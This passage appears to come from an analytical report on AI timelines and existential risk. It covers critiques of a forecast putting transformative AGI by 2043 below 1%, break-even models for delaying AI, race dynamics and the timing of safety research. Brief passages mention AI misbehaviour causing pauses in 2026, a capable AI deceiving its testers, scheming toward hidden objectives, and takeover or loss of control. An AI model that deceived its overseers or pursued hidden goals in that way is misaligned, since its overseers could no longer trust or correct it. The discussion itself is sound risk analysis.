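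Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned towards the lower forecasts, at perhaps 30% for Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They settled on 40% for any severe war because they expected progress towards AGI to make war more likely. They attributed a 7% chance of derailment to nuclear war between great powers (a 10% chance of war times a 70% chance that it is severe enough). Other wars account for the remaining 23 or so percentage points of derailment risk from war.

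The 90% chance of avoiding derailment by a pandemic combines a 95% chance for natural pandemics with a 95% chance for engineered ones. The natural figure is based on a yearly risk of about 1% for a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 influenza, or 18% over twenty years, and on the assumption that most such pandemics would not delay AI past the deadline. Even so, a 5% chance of derailment by a natural pandemic over twenty years is about 0.26% a year. That is two to five times the rate at which participants in the 2022 tournament expected a natural pandemic to kill 1% of humanity, whether or not it delayed AI.

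For engineered pandemics, their sources suggested a 2% to 6% chance over twenty years. The top of that range comes from Ord's estimate of about a 3% chance of existential catastrophe within a century, or 0.6% over twenty years. They multiplied this by ten because a pandemic could derail AI without killing everyone.

The forecast gives a 5% chance that a depression derails AGI. It counts the Great Depression, when American patent applications fell by more than 40%, as the only such event in about 200 years, which implies a 10% chance of another in twenty years. It then assumes that half of such depressions would delay AGI past 2043. One critic saw no slowdown in research papers, patents or the size of AI models after past financial crises, and would replace the half with a tenth. This correction is reasonable, but it only raises the chance of avoiding derailment by a depression from 95% to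 99%, and the overall probability of AGI by 2043 is still 0.4%.

All five figures depend on transformative AGI arriving late in the period, probably in the last five years, if it arrives at all. If AGI would otherwise have arrived at a random time in those five years, a war that delays it by four years pushes it past the deadline 80% of the time. If it would have arrived at a random time between 2027 and the end of 2042, that falls to 25%. With a two-year delay, the figures are 40% and 12.5%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accept this, and advise readers who expect AI within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the derailment risks substantially.

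### Does multiplying ten probabilities mislead?

Several critics accused the paper of the "multiple-stage fallacy", making an event look unlikely by dividing it into many steps and giving each a middling probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had anticipated this objection and discuss the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying even odds across six stages. Multiplying was valid, but Silver should have raised the odds for later stages. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than expected, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50%.

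The same mistake is possible with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each of five steps has a 90% chance of success if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each step then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying the five averages gives 3%. But the chance of completing all five is 30%, because if AGI is easy, they will probably all succeed. To get 30% by multiplying, she has to estimate each step assuming the earlier ones succeeded, which raises her estimates from 50% for the first step to 82%, 89%, 90% and 90% for the rest.

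The paper's technical probabilities of 60%, 40%, 16%, 60% and 46% do not climb like this. They could still be right, since later steps may be harder. When a critic objected that cheap AI and large-scale chip production tend to go together, Sanders agreed, and said that the 46% for chips and electricity was conditional on success at the earlier steps and would otherwise have been much lower.

This answer is good in principle, but the 46% still looks too low because it is based on equal odds for seven levels of demand, from fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers to more than a billion. An AGI that runs for less than $25 an hour should be more likely to need few chips than many. Using only the four lowest levels would raise the 46% to 79% and the total to 0.7%.

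Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also defend the method by pointing out that it gives 41% for 2100. This shows that the method can produce a high number when most of the factors are close to 100%, but not that their factors for 2043 are right. Modest errors in those factors would compound quickly. Raising each technical probability by half would take the total from 0.4% to 3%. Doubling every technical factor, up to a maximum of 100%, and ignoring deliberate slowdowns would give 14%, which is within the judges' range, although they say it would barely get the total above 10%.

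Another objection is that success at one step can make up for weakness at another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, and a cleverer AI can manage with clumsier robots. One critic compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random numbers is above average by calculating the chance that every number is above average. The first chance is 50%, but the second is only 3%.

Sanders replied that using conditional probabilities solves this problem, but it does so only if each estimate accounts for how well the earlier steps went. He explained the 60% for algorithms as the chance of having algorithms that learn nearly any human task with realistic time and computing power. But the third factor is the chance that AGI will be cheap enough to run, so an algorithm that needs too much computing power could count against AGI twice, and the critic has the stronger argument here.

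### What "derailment" assumes

The derailment factors raised a similar question. If the technical steps have only a 1% chance of succeeding by 2043, any success would probably come just before the deadline, leaving almost no time for a war to derail it afterwards. Sanders answered that derailment comes before success. The 38% is the chance that nothing derails a world that would otherwise have reached transformative AGI by 2043.

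That makes the multiplication valid, but the evidence doesn't always match the definition. The estimates for Taiwan start from today's world, where most advanced chips come from the island. A world on course to build enough chips to replace most workers would probably have many more factories elsewhere. Sanders accepted that the estimate of the Taiwan risk might be too high for this reason.

Critics also doubted that losing TSMC would matter so much, since Samsung and Intel were only a generation or two behind. Sanders explained that a chip designer would need a few years to win factory space from other customers, adapt its designs to Samsung's process and wait for new factories. This is convincing, but he also said that a delay of a few years might have a 50% chance of pushing AGI past 2043, while the paper gives severe wars a 75% chance of doing so. Using 50% would raise the chance of avoiding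 derailment by war from 70% to 80%, and the overall forecast to 0.46%.

Derailments might also cause one another. A critic suggested that the First World War led to the Great Depression, which led to the Second World War. Sanders thought that the past century's worst wars, pandemics and recessions looked fairly independent, which is doubtful, since troop movements helped spread the 1918 influenza and the Depression helped bring the Nazis to power. But the dispute makes little difference to the result. Even if all the other derailments happened only in futures that war had already derailed, the chance of avoiding them all would be 70%, and the overall probability of AGI by 2043 would be 0.7%.

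### Events that could speed AI up

The paper lists five kinds of events that could slow AI down but none that could speed it up. One critic added three: an international race, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive superintelligent AI, and an economic boom that brings in much more investment. If each had a 5% chance of bringing transformative AGI forward to before 2043, their combined chance would be about 14%. Sanders agreed that including such events was very reasonable and would lead to much higher numbers.

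The critic's 5% is only an illustration and is probably too high for anyone who accepts the paper's technical estimates. If transformative AGI is decades away, a boost would seldom speed it up enough to arrive by 2043. And the technical factors already include some chance that AI speeds up manufacturing. Still, the "<1%" in the title depends on such boosts being almost impossible. If each of the three boosts had a 0.2% chance of success, the total would reach 1%.

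War might be one of these boosts. Another critic saw a 20% chance that an invasion of Taiwan would make transformative AGI by 2043 more likely. The critic put the chance higher if war began by 2030 and near zero if it began in 2041. Governments at war fund new weapons, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. But AI needs advanced chips, and this war could cut off the supply. So 20% seems plausible if the war spares the chip factories and too high if it destroys them.

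### How the assumptions look in late 2026

The 16% for running costs is the lowest of the ten factors. It is based on an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They thought computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expected hardware to improve no more than about a hundredfold in fifteen years.

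A critic tested this estimate on self-driving cars. If driving takes 1% of the brain, it should need at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second, but existing systems used about 10¹⁴. Sanders replied that those cars learned slowly and coped badly with unfamiliar places, so they had not really matched human drivers. He said that self-driving taxis across America by 2030 would fit his view, but that cars that could quickly learn to drive in new countries would be strong evidence against it. Events by 2025 were close to what he expected, with Waymo selling driverless rides in several American cities and General Motors no longer funding its rival, Cruise.

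The price of using AI has fallen quickly. In 2023 OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens (fragments of words) for GPT-4, and in 2025 it charged $2 for the more capable GPT-4.1. The cost of a finished task has not always fallen as fast, because newer models often generate much more text to complete one.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected AI to speed up its own development only gradually. They noted that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, and computers helped to design better computers, without a sudden explosion in growth. In the discussion, Sanders argued that even human-level AI at human cost would not change much at first, because research is limited more by spending than by a shortage of clever people. METR's 2026 estimate is evidence against this, though very uncertain. It implies that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about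 1.7. Faster software progress also does not build robots or chip factories, which account for two of the paper's ten factors.

The paper also cited Anthropic's valuation of about $4 billion in early 2023 as a sign that informed investors did not expect transformative AGI by 2043. In November 2026 the company raised $81.3 billion from its share sale, about twenty times that valuation. By the paper's own reasoning, this suggests that investors now do expect transformative AGI by 2043. The paper's prediction that nobody will spend $1 trillion on a single model by 2030 is still open.

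The political forecasts have been tested less. The superforecasters' five years ended in July 2026 without a war over Taiwan, but they had given an 86% chance of no war. AI caused some delay in 2026, but by misbehaving rather than by advising caution. The pauses lasted weeks, so they would matter to this forecast only if transformative AGI were due within weeks of the deadline.

Someone who now regards the algorithms, fast learning and low running costs as certain, and keeps the paper's other figures, gets a total of 10%. Without derailments, the total would be 28%. Derailments therefore lower her forecast by 17 percentage points, compared with less than one in the original forecast. The rest of her doubt is about robots, chips and electricity.

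The 2043 question could also resolve "no" after AI has transformed the world. AI might do nearly all cognitive work by 2030 while robot cleaners still cost $40 an hour. Sanders himself thought that AGI by 2043 was much more likely than transformative AGI. Yet the paper concludes that the main problems of existential risk will not become urgent within twenty years, so "we have time for this critical work to proceed". This does not follow, because an AI too expensive to replace a cleaner could still be dangerous. Dropping the requirements for low running costs and robots raises the overall probability to 4%, and also dropping the requirement for chips and electricity raises it to 9%.

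If transformative AGI has not arrived by 2043, that alone will not settle who was right. Sanders gave it a 0.4% chance of arriving by then and a judge gave it 45%, so both thought it more likely not to arrive. Someone would still have to work out whether a war, a law or the price of robots had prevented it.

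## Whether later arrival lowers or raises total risk

A forecast of when advanced AI will arrive doesn't show whether a later arrival would be better. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that delay exposes the world to state hazards such as nuclear war for longer, but also gives people more time to make the step to advanced AI safer. Delay lowers total risk only if it reduces the risk from that step faster than it adds risk from state hazards.

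### The break-even condition

Let *p* be the chance that AI's arrival causes a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers, and let *h* be the yearly hazard of a disaster that is just as final. Humanity comes through if no such disaster happens during the wait and AI then causes no catastrophe. For a wait of *t* years, the chance of both is

e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *p*)

One more year of waiting shrinks the first factor by a fraction *h*. If *p* falls by an amount *d* during that year, the second factor grows by a fraction *d*/(1 − *p*). Waiting therefore improves the chance of survival as long as

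*d* / (1 − *p*) > *h*

If *p* is 20% and *h* is 0.2%, *p* must fall by 0.2% × 0.8, or 0.16 percentage points, a year for waiting to break even. If a year of safety research lowers *p* by one point, waiting that year raises the chance of survival from 80% to 80.8%, but if it lowers *p* by only 0.1 points, the chance falls to 79.9%. Bostrom attributes an equivalent rule to a 2021 model by Binder.

Dividing by 1 − *p* matters most when AI is very dangerous. A disaster during the wait adds to total risk only in futures where AI would have gone well. If *p* is 90%, only a tenth of futures are like that, so a fall in *p* of 0.02 percentage points a year is enough to justify waiting.

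A hazard of 0.2% is also high for this purpose. It comes from the top of the range for disasters that kill a tenth of humanity, and humanity would probably recover from most of those. Ord's estimates for permanent disasters not caused by AI come to about 0.07% a year, which lowers the break-even fall to about 0.06 points.

The condition assumes that safe AI ends all the other hazards. If it merely reduced them from *h* to some lower rate, waiting would add only the difference between the two rates to the total risk, so an AI that halved the other hazards would halve the break-even fall in *p*. If AI made other disasters more likely, waiting would be right even if *p* never fell. The assumption is easier to accept for asteroids, which a superintelligence could presumably learn to deflect, than for nuclear war, since an AI that faithfully served one government might do nothing to reassure another.

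### McAleese's case for waiting

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on aligning AI with human goals would lower this by about one percentage point. Delay also prolongs exposure to nuclear war, environmental damage and natural disasters. From Ord's estimates, he put the combined existential risk from these at 0.003% a year.

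McAleese concludes that a year of waiting removes 300 times as much risk as it adds. His case looks even stronger under the break-even condition, because at *p* = 50% a one-point fall is worth 2% and the ratio is more than 600.

But the 0.003% figure leaves out most of the non-AI risk that Ord sees, which comes from new technologies such as engineered pathogens. McAleese treats these as step hazards too, and Ord's estimates for them add up to about 8% over a century. These risks are the best argument for hurrying, because an aligned superintelligence that came first could help humanity through the later steps. If AI were delayed, humanity might have to take several dangerous steps without that help and then still face the risk from AI.

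This argument counts against a short delay that lets a dangerous technology arrive before superintelligence, but much less against a long one. For example, a new technology might arrive next year with a one-in-thirty chance of ending civilisation, and only a superintelligence could make it safe. On McAleese's numbers, launching AI now gives a 50% chance of survival. Waiting one year gives 49.3%, because the one-point gain in the chance of surviving AI does not make up for the new danger. Waiting two years gives 50.3%, and each further year raises the chance again.

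The weakest part of McAleese's model is the assumption that risk falls by a steady one point a year. Researchers usually solve the easiest problems first, so getting from 2% to 1% could take far longer than getting from 50% to 49%. McAleese expected this to be offset by a growing number of researchers working on AI increasingly similar to the eventual system. That is a guess, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it. If research instead removed 2% of the remaining risk each year, the first year's fall would still be one point, and even with Ord's 8% spread over the century, delay would keep lowering total risk for about 120 years.

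A more serious problem is that delay might raise *p*. If computer chips kept getting cheaper while AI made no progress, many more groups could eventually afford to build a superintelligence, including ones with no safety staff. A war between great powers would make it harder for them to cooperate on safety. McAleese accepts both points, and prefers to slow all dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, such as defences against pandemics. This would remove much of the downside of delaying AI, but it requires even more coordination than delaying AI alone.

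### The case for faster progress

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that concern for humanity's survival should typically favour faster technological progress. In its simplest model, the yearly hazard depends only on the level of technology. Humanity has to pass through every level on the way to a safer one, so the total risk depends on how long it spends at each.

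For example, if passing through the dangerous levels takes a century and the hazard is 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5%. At twice the speed, it takes fifty years and the chance falls to 4.9%. People living through the acceleration might see the hazard rise, because risky inventions would come sooner, and wrongly conclude that they were worse off.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster progress can lower total risk only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Stopping progress doesn't prevent catastrophe in the model either, because the hazard then stays at its present level permanently. They add that returning to 1924 technology might make the world safer for a while, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

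The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that humanity is in a temporary "time of perils" after which the danger will fall. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge, he has emphasised that people mostly assert the time-of-perils claim without a strong defence. His doubt also affects the break-even condition, because if advanced AI would leave the world about as dangerous as before, launching it early would not make us safer from other disasters, and any fall in *p* would be a reason to wait.

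Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer with a second model, in which society can give up consumption to buy safety. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard can then rise and later fall, as some kinds of pollution have in countries that grew rich.

In the model, the hazard is proportional to

*A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

where *A* is the level of technology, *x* is the share of possible output that society consumes, and *β* is larger than *α*. Take *α* = 1 and *β* = 2. If technology doubles and society consumes the same share as before, the hazard doubles. But society could instead keep its consumption at the old level, which is now half of what it could produce. Halving *x* divides the hazard by four, so the two changes together cut it in half.

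Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of this work, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current model is robust to his criticism. The model does give a reason why danger might fall, which the hypothesis alone did not. But the result depends on *β* being larger than *α*, meaning that safety spending can outpace the dangers of new technology, and this is assumed rather than measured. The model also has a single planner choosing for all of civilisation, whereas a rich country that can pay for its own pandemic defences can't simply pay a rival to hold back.

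Even if the model is right, it gives little support for speeding up AI alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that their first result covers only a balanced acceleration, in which everything that affects the hazard speeds up together. In one of their examples, dangerous technology speeds up while protective measures improve on their own schedule, and the acceleration turns a real chance of long-term survival into certain catastrophe. Making AI more capable without speeding up safety research would be unbalanced in the same way.

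Their main models also describe state hazard, whereas the danger of building AI is mostly step hazard, which comes from making a transition. For step hazard, they find that speed has an ambiguous effect. Doing an experiment sooner doesn't change the risk if the experiment is equally dangerous whenever people do it, but raises the risk if safety research makes it less dangerous every year. Their argument therefore supports general economic growth and faster vaccines better than it supports an earlier superintelligence.

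### Counting the deaths of people now alive

The arguments so far concern only whether humanity survives. Bostrom (2026) instead considers which launch date for superintelligence would be best for people alive today, a standpoint philosophers call person-affecting. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that a superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

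In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching at once lengthens their lives on average if (1 − *p*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *p* below 97%. If superintelligence raised the 40 years only to 60, the limit on *p* would be 33%.

When Bostrom adds the option of waiting, ordinary mortality of 2.5% a year takes the place of *h*. The best wait is then

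*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the risk of launching today, *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting never pays. The table shows some of the results.

| Share of the remaining AI risk removed each year | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
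|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no wait | no wait | no wait | 14 years |
| 10% | no wait | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits are best only when AI is very dangerous and safety progress is neither very fast nor negligible. If progress is very slow, waiting usually adds too little safety to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If it is very fast, the safety work is soon finished and a long wait is unnecessary.

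At a 20% risk, *p* would have to fall by about 1.9 percentage points a year for waiting to increase living people's life expectancy, about twelve times the 0.16 points in the earlier example. If *p* fell by one point a year, waiting would improve humanity's chance of survival but reduce living people's life expectancy.

Some of these results depend heavily on the assumptions. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best wait for a 50% risk that shrinks by 1% a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best wait falls back to zero. Results in the middle of the table change less. Bostrom also tries a version in which extra years matter less to people who already expect many. In that version, the best wait for a 50% risk that shrinks by 10% a year is about eight years, after which the launch would still have a one-in-five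 chance of killing everyone.

### Fast to AGI, then a pause

Bostrom favors reaching AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can examine the actual system and get its help. In most of his scenarios, safety work before AGI removes 5% or 10% of the remaining risk each year. Once AGI exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, falls to 25% for the following year, and later drops to 2%.

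At these rates, the first 16 months of a pause cut the risk roughly in half. Before AGI exists, when the risk falls by 5% a year, halving it would take more than twelve years. If AGI is ten years away and a launch today would carry a 20% risk, the model's best option would be to reach AGI immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for 16 months.

Bostrom assumes the burst of progress, and the advice depends on it. One reason to expect something like it is that researchers can't test a system nobody has built. But a sufficiently capable AI might deceive the people testing it, in which case the months after AGI could be less productive than the years before.

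Bostrom also models tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail than a safe one. The best plan is then to follow a rule that bases the launch date on the test results, rather than fixing the date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing shortens the wait by two years because systems that keep passing can launch early, but it slightly raises the risk.

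A pause could also go wrong in ways the formulas leave out. People might call one too early and lose patience before it was useful. A ban with an exception for national security could move the work into military programmes, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom is most comfortable with a leading company pausing while it is ahead, since that pause ends automatically when a rival catches up. But such a lead is a few months at best, well short of 16 months. At his rates, a six-month pause would reduce the risk by about a third, not a half.

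### Objections to Bostrom

In *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom's paper and an essay by Amodei, Häggström calls the push to accelerate AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He objects that Bostrom's analysis leaves out future generations, although Bostrom's own earlier work did much to persuade people that those generations matter, and that it measures years of good life while largely ignoring what people want. He expects most people would react with disbelief if offered a thousand-year life in exchange for even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030. He thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

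Polling gives some support to his point about preferences. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, cites a February 2026 Pew survey in which 63% of respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. But the respondents were all American, and they were not choosing between a longer life and a risk of extinction.

Bostrom has replied to readers who raised similar objections online. He thinks the person-affecting standpoint may be one part of a more plausible view and that it is useful to work out its implications separately, but he doesn't claim that it is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. On consent, he replies that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision whoever makes it. Häggström anticipated part of this defence but rejects it, because policymakers may act on the slogan and ignore the caveats. Bostrom agreed that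 this was plausible when a reader made the same prediction.

The most telling objection came from a reader who reran the model. With a 20% AI risk that shrinks by 10% a year, the best wait for living people is 8 months. The reader found that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations would wait 11 years. The risk would then be 6%, compared with about 19% after 8 months, and they would still expect to live about 1,000 years. So people who care mostly about themselves and their families, but a little about humanity's future, should favor a much longer wait than 8 months.

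Other readers asked why superintelligence should be the only way to avoid death, and suggested research on ageing or cryonics (preserving bodies at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them). Bostrom agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait, but noted that longevity research has been slow and that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics. In one scenario in his model, with an 80% initial risk, a medical breakthrough that cut death rates to the level he expects from superintelligence would lengthen the best pause from 6 years to 18.

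### Why the reason for a delay matters

In the models so far, somebody chooses the arrival date. In practice the date mostly results from competition, and *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, shows that the same delay can lower or raise *p* depending on its cause. In their model, a more crowded race pushes firms to spend on speed rather than safety, so merging firms would make AGI later and safer.

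Taking resources away from firms also delays AGI, but does not always make AGI safer. If the number of firms is above a critical level, extra resources go into a more dangerous race. Below that level, extra resources make AGI arrive sooner and more safely, because firms can put more into both speed and safety. When there are few firms, a limit on computing power could therefore make AGI both later and more dangerous, even if no other disaster threatened during the delay.

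Above the critical level, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Dziuda explains that they do so because a catastrophe would harm a firm whether or not it had taken part. Suppose success is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −100 to every firm, and *p*, the probability of catastrophe, is 20%. A firm that wins the race can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, which is still better than the −20 it can expect if a rival wins.

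On these numbers, such a race might also be easier to stop than it looks. If every firm stopped, each would get 0. A firm that broke the agreement and built AGI alone would expect −12, so no firm would have a reason to cheat. But firms disagree about *p*. A firm that put it at 2% would expect 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100, or +7.8, and would keep building even if the others stopped. Better evidence about the danger could therefore slow the race more than appeals to conscience would.

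According to UChicago Harris, a single firm can also make the race safer by convincingly committing to caution, because its competitors should then slow down too. A public AGI project designed for safety could have a similar effect. It is hard to make such a commitment convincing because a firm can withdraw it, as Anthropic did in February 2026. The model is theoretical, so it shows the direction of the effect each policy might have, but not the size of the effect or how many firms are too many.

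### Disagreements about facts and about interests

The dispute is partly about facts and partly about whose interests count. The table separates the two for an AI that would have a 20% risk if launched today. The first two rows use Bostrom's formula, and the last two use the break-even condition.

| What matters | Best wait if 1% of the AI risk goes each year | Best wait if 10% goes each year |
|---|---|---|
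| Life expectancy of people now alive, if AI raises it to 1,400 years | none | 8 months |
| Life expectancy of people now alive, if AI raises it to 60 years | none | 11 years |
| Humanity's survival, with other hazards at 0.2% a year | 19 years | 23 years |
| Humanity's survival, with other hazards at 0.07% a year | 112 years | 32 years |

Counting humanity's survival instead of Bostrom's 1,400 years changes the best wait by decades, even if estimates of AI's danger stay the same. No experiment could settle which to count, because the choice depends on whether people who don't yet exist have a claim on people alive today, and how much that claim weighs against the life of someone who will die next year.

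The same kind of conflict exists among people now alive. An 85-year-old has much less to lose from an early launch than her granddaughter does, and is less likely to live to see a late one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, who include many of the old and sick, would favour an earlier date. Häggström's demand for consent is also about values, though a survey could find out what people would consent to.

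The other disagreements are over facts, such as how quickly safety research lowers *p*, whether that research speeds up once AGI exists, whether superintelligence would cure ageing, and whether it would end the danger of war. Thorstad's dispute with Trammell and Aschenbrenner over whether richer societies become safer is also factual. Nobody has measured how much *p* falls each year, so the most important number in every model is a guess.

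Which facts matter depends on what is valued. If only humanity's survival counts, neither a cure for ageing nor a nuclear war from which civilisation fully recovers is relevant to the timing. If only living people count, such a war matters a great deal, but the yearly risk of extinction hardly matters because it is much smaller than the 2.5% chance of dying from ordinary causes.

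## When research finishes after its deadline

The case for delaying AI depends on what safety researchers would do with the extra time. Nobody knows when they will finish or when advanced AI will arrive, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance that the AI arrives first.

### Comparing two uncertain dates

Suppose safety research needs 5 years on average and advanced AI is 4 years away on average. Each date follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 2 years. The gap between them then follows a normal distribution too, and on average the research is a year late. The chance that it is late at all is

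*P* = Φ( (*m*ₛ − *m*ₐ) / √(*σ*ₛ² + *σ*ₐ² − 2*ρσ*ₛ*σ*ₐ) )

where *m*ₛ and *m*ₐ are the average dates for safety research and AI, *σ*ₛ and *σ*ₐ are their standard deviations, and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the dates are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of √8, or 2.8 years. The average gap of one year is 0.35 of that, which gives a 64% chance of being late.

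| | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AI 4 years away on average | 64% | 79% |
| AI 6 years away on average | 36% | 21% |

The chance that safety research finishes late rises from 64% if the two dates are independent to 79% if their correlation is 0.8. Safety research is behind on average, so it finishes in time only if it goes unusually well or AI takes unusually long. But when the dates are correlated and AI takes seven years, safety research usually takes longer too, so the gap stays close to its average of one year. Some correlation is likely, since both kinds of research need the same chips and get help from AI.

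Extra time also helps more when the date AI arrives and the date the research finishes are correlated. If AI arrives two years later, the chance that the research finishes late falls by 58 percentage points when the dates are correlated, compared with 28 when they are independent. But a chip shortage that delayed both dates by two years would leave that chance unchanged.

These figures assume that the research succeeds eventually and that developers use it at once. If developers took a year to adopt the result, the 64% would rise to 76%. If there were also a one-in-five chance that the problem has no solution, it would rise to 81%.

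### What would count as solving alignment?

A forecast of whether alignment will be "solved before AGI" needs to define both "solved" and "AGI". One person might call alignment solved once a method makes a single model safe, while another might require a method that works on every later model.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, suggest aiming for a well-calibrated estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. A forecaster could adapt this goal by asking whether independent assessors will put the chance of scheming below 1% before a named AI milestone. This would still measure what the assessors believe, and they could be wrong.

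Forecasts of an AI takeover are a poor substitute for forecasts of whether alignment will be solved in time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites a forecasting group that gave a 25% chance of takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5% to 10%. Someone who gives a 10% chance of takeover may give less than a 90% chance that alignment will be solved in time, because she thinks AI could turn out harmless without a solution or never become capable of a takeover.

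### When to do the work if the deadline is uncertain

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that people should leave most research on specific dangers until later. His main reason was what he called nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another kind mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

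Other work benefits from an early start. Ord's examples were choosing a better direction, learning skills and recruiting people, since an hour of recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later. He also saw some reason to start early on research that has to happen in stages, but was less sure of this. He recommended focusing on direction, skills and growth for about a decade, then doing more research on specific risks. If AI arrives in 2030, that schedule leaves about six years for the research.

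Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, objected that only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives early, while many others will have time to prepare for AI that arrives late. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the following 50.

He assumed that nobody knows how hard the safety problem is, so that each doubling of total work adds about the same chance of solving it. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra researcher-year is therefore worth ten times as much on a problem that will receive 100 in total as on one that will receive 1,000. The value of work aimed at early arrival, compared with work aimed at late arrival, is the product of three ratios:

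- how likely early arrival is compared with late arrival (0.22)
- how useful today's work would be in each case (1.5 times as useful for early arrival)
- how much work each problem will receive in total (10 times as much for late arrival).

The numbers are median guesses by a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They multiply to 3.3, so work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable even though early arrival was much less likely.

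A second model assumes that work attracts more work, so a 1% increase today remains a 1% increase until the deadline. Late arrival then no longer lowers a project's value, which depends instead on how much work its problem has already received. With the median guesses, work aimed at late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between the two models.

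The individual guesses varied so much that multiplying the lowest ones in the first model gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. The model is more useful for showing how the result changes when forecasts change. Many people now think arrival by 2035, the end of Cotton-Barratt's early period, is about as likely as not. If early and late arrival are equally likely and the other medians still hold, the ratio in favour of early-arrival work is 15 to 1 in the first model and 3 to 1 in the second.

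Ord returned to the question in 2026 in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. His median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years away. Under that forecast, a five-year project keeps about 80% of its expected value, so it is worth doing if it would achieve more than 1.25 times as much as a quick one. Under Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, the same project would have a slightly greater than even chance of finishing late, so it would have to achieve more than twice as much as the quick one.

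Ord guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should still choose it about half the time. He told Robert Wiblin in a 2026 interview that he wants a balanced mix of work aimed at early and late arrival. That is reasonable advice for a whole field, but one person can't divide a career so neatly, and her own dates matter more to her choice.

### Gan's model of safety knowledge

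The economist Li Gan models safety research as a stock of knowledge that must reach a certain level before AI becomes too dangerous, rather than as a project with a single finishing date. His model covers the period from the Automated Coder to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During this period, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and safety research.

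The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of control over AI. Its monthly hazard is

(*h* + *kv*) × e^(−*S*)

where *h* is the state hazard of running the current model, *k* is the step hazard of each unit of progress, *v* is the speed of progress, and *S* is safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves the hazard, and the knowledge goes on protecting later models.

A regulator promises to cap the monthly hazard and to let no milestone come more than 12 months late. In Gan's main scenario, the cap is 4.9% for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The 12 months represent the time a foreign rival would need to catch up.

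Gan then calculates how much safety research the company needs to meet the ceiling. Without safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 per month, about 57 times the ceiling. Reducing it to the ceiling takes 5.84 halvings. If all the computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.94 months, so the company would need at least 17.2 months.

The company has 30 months available, 18 months of development at full speed plus the 12 months of permitted delay. It also has to develop the AI in that time, and safety research may be less productive than Gan assumes. If the research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, the company can't keep both promises under any policy.

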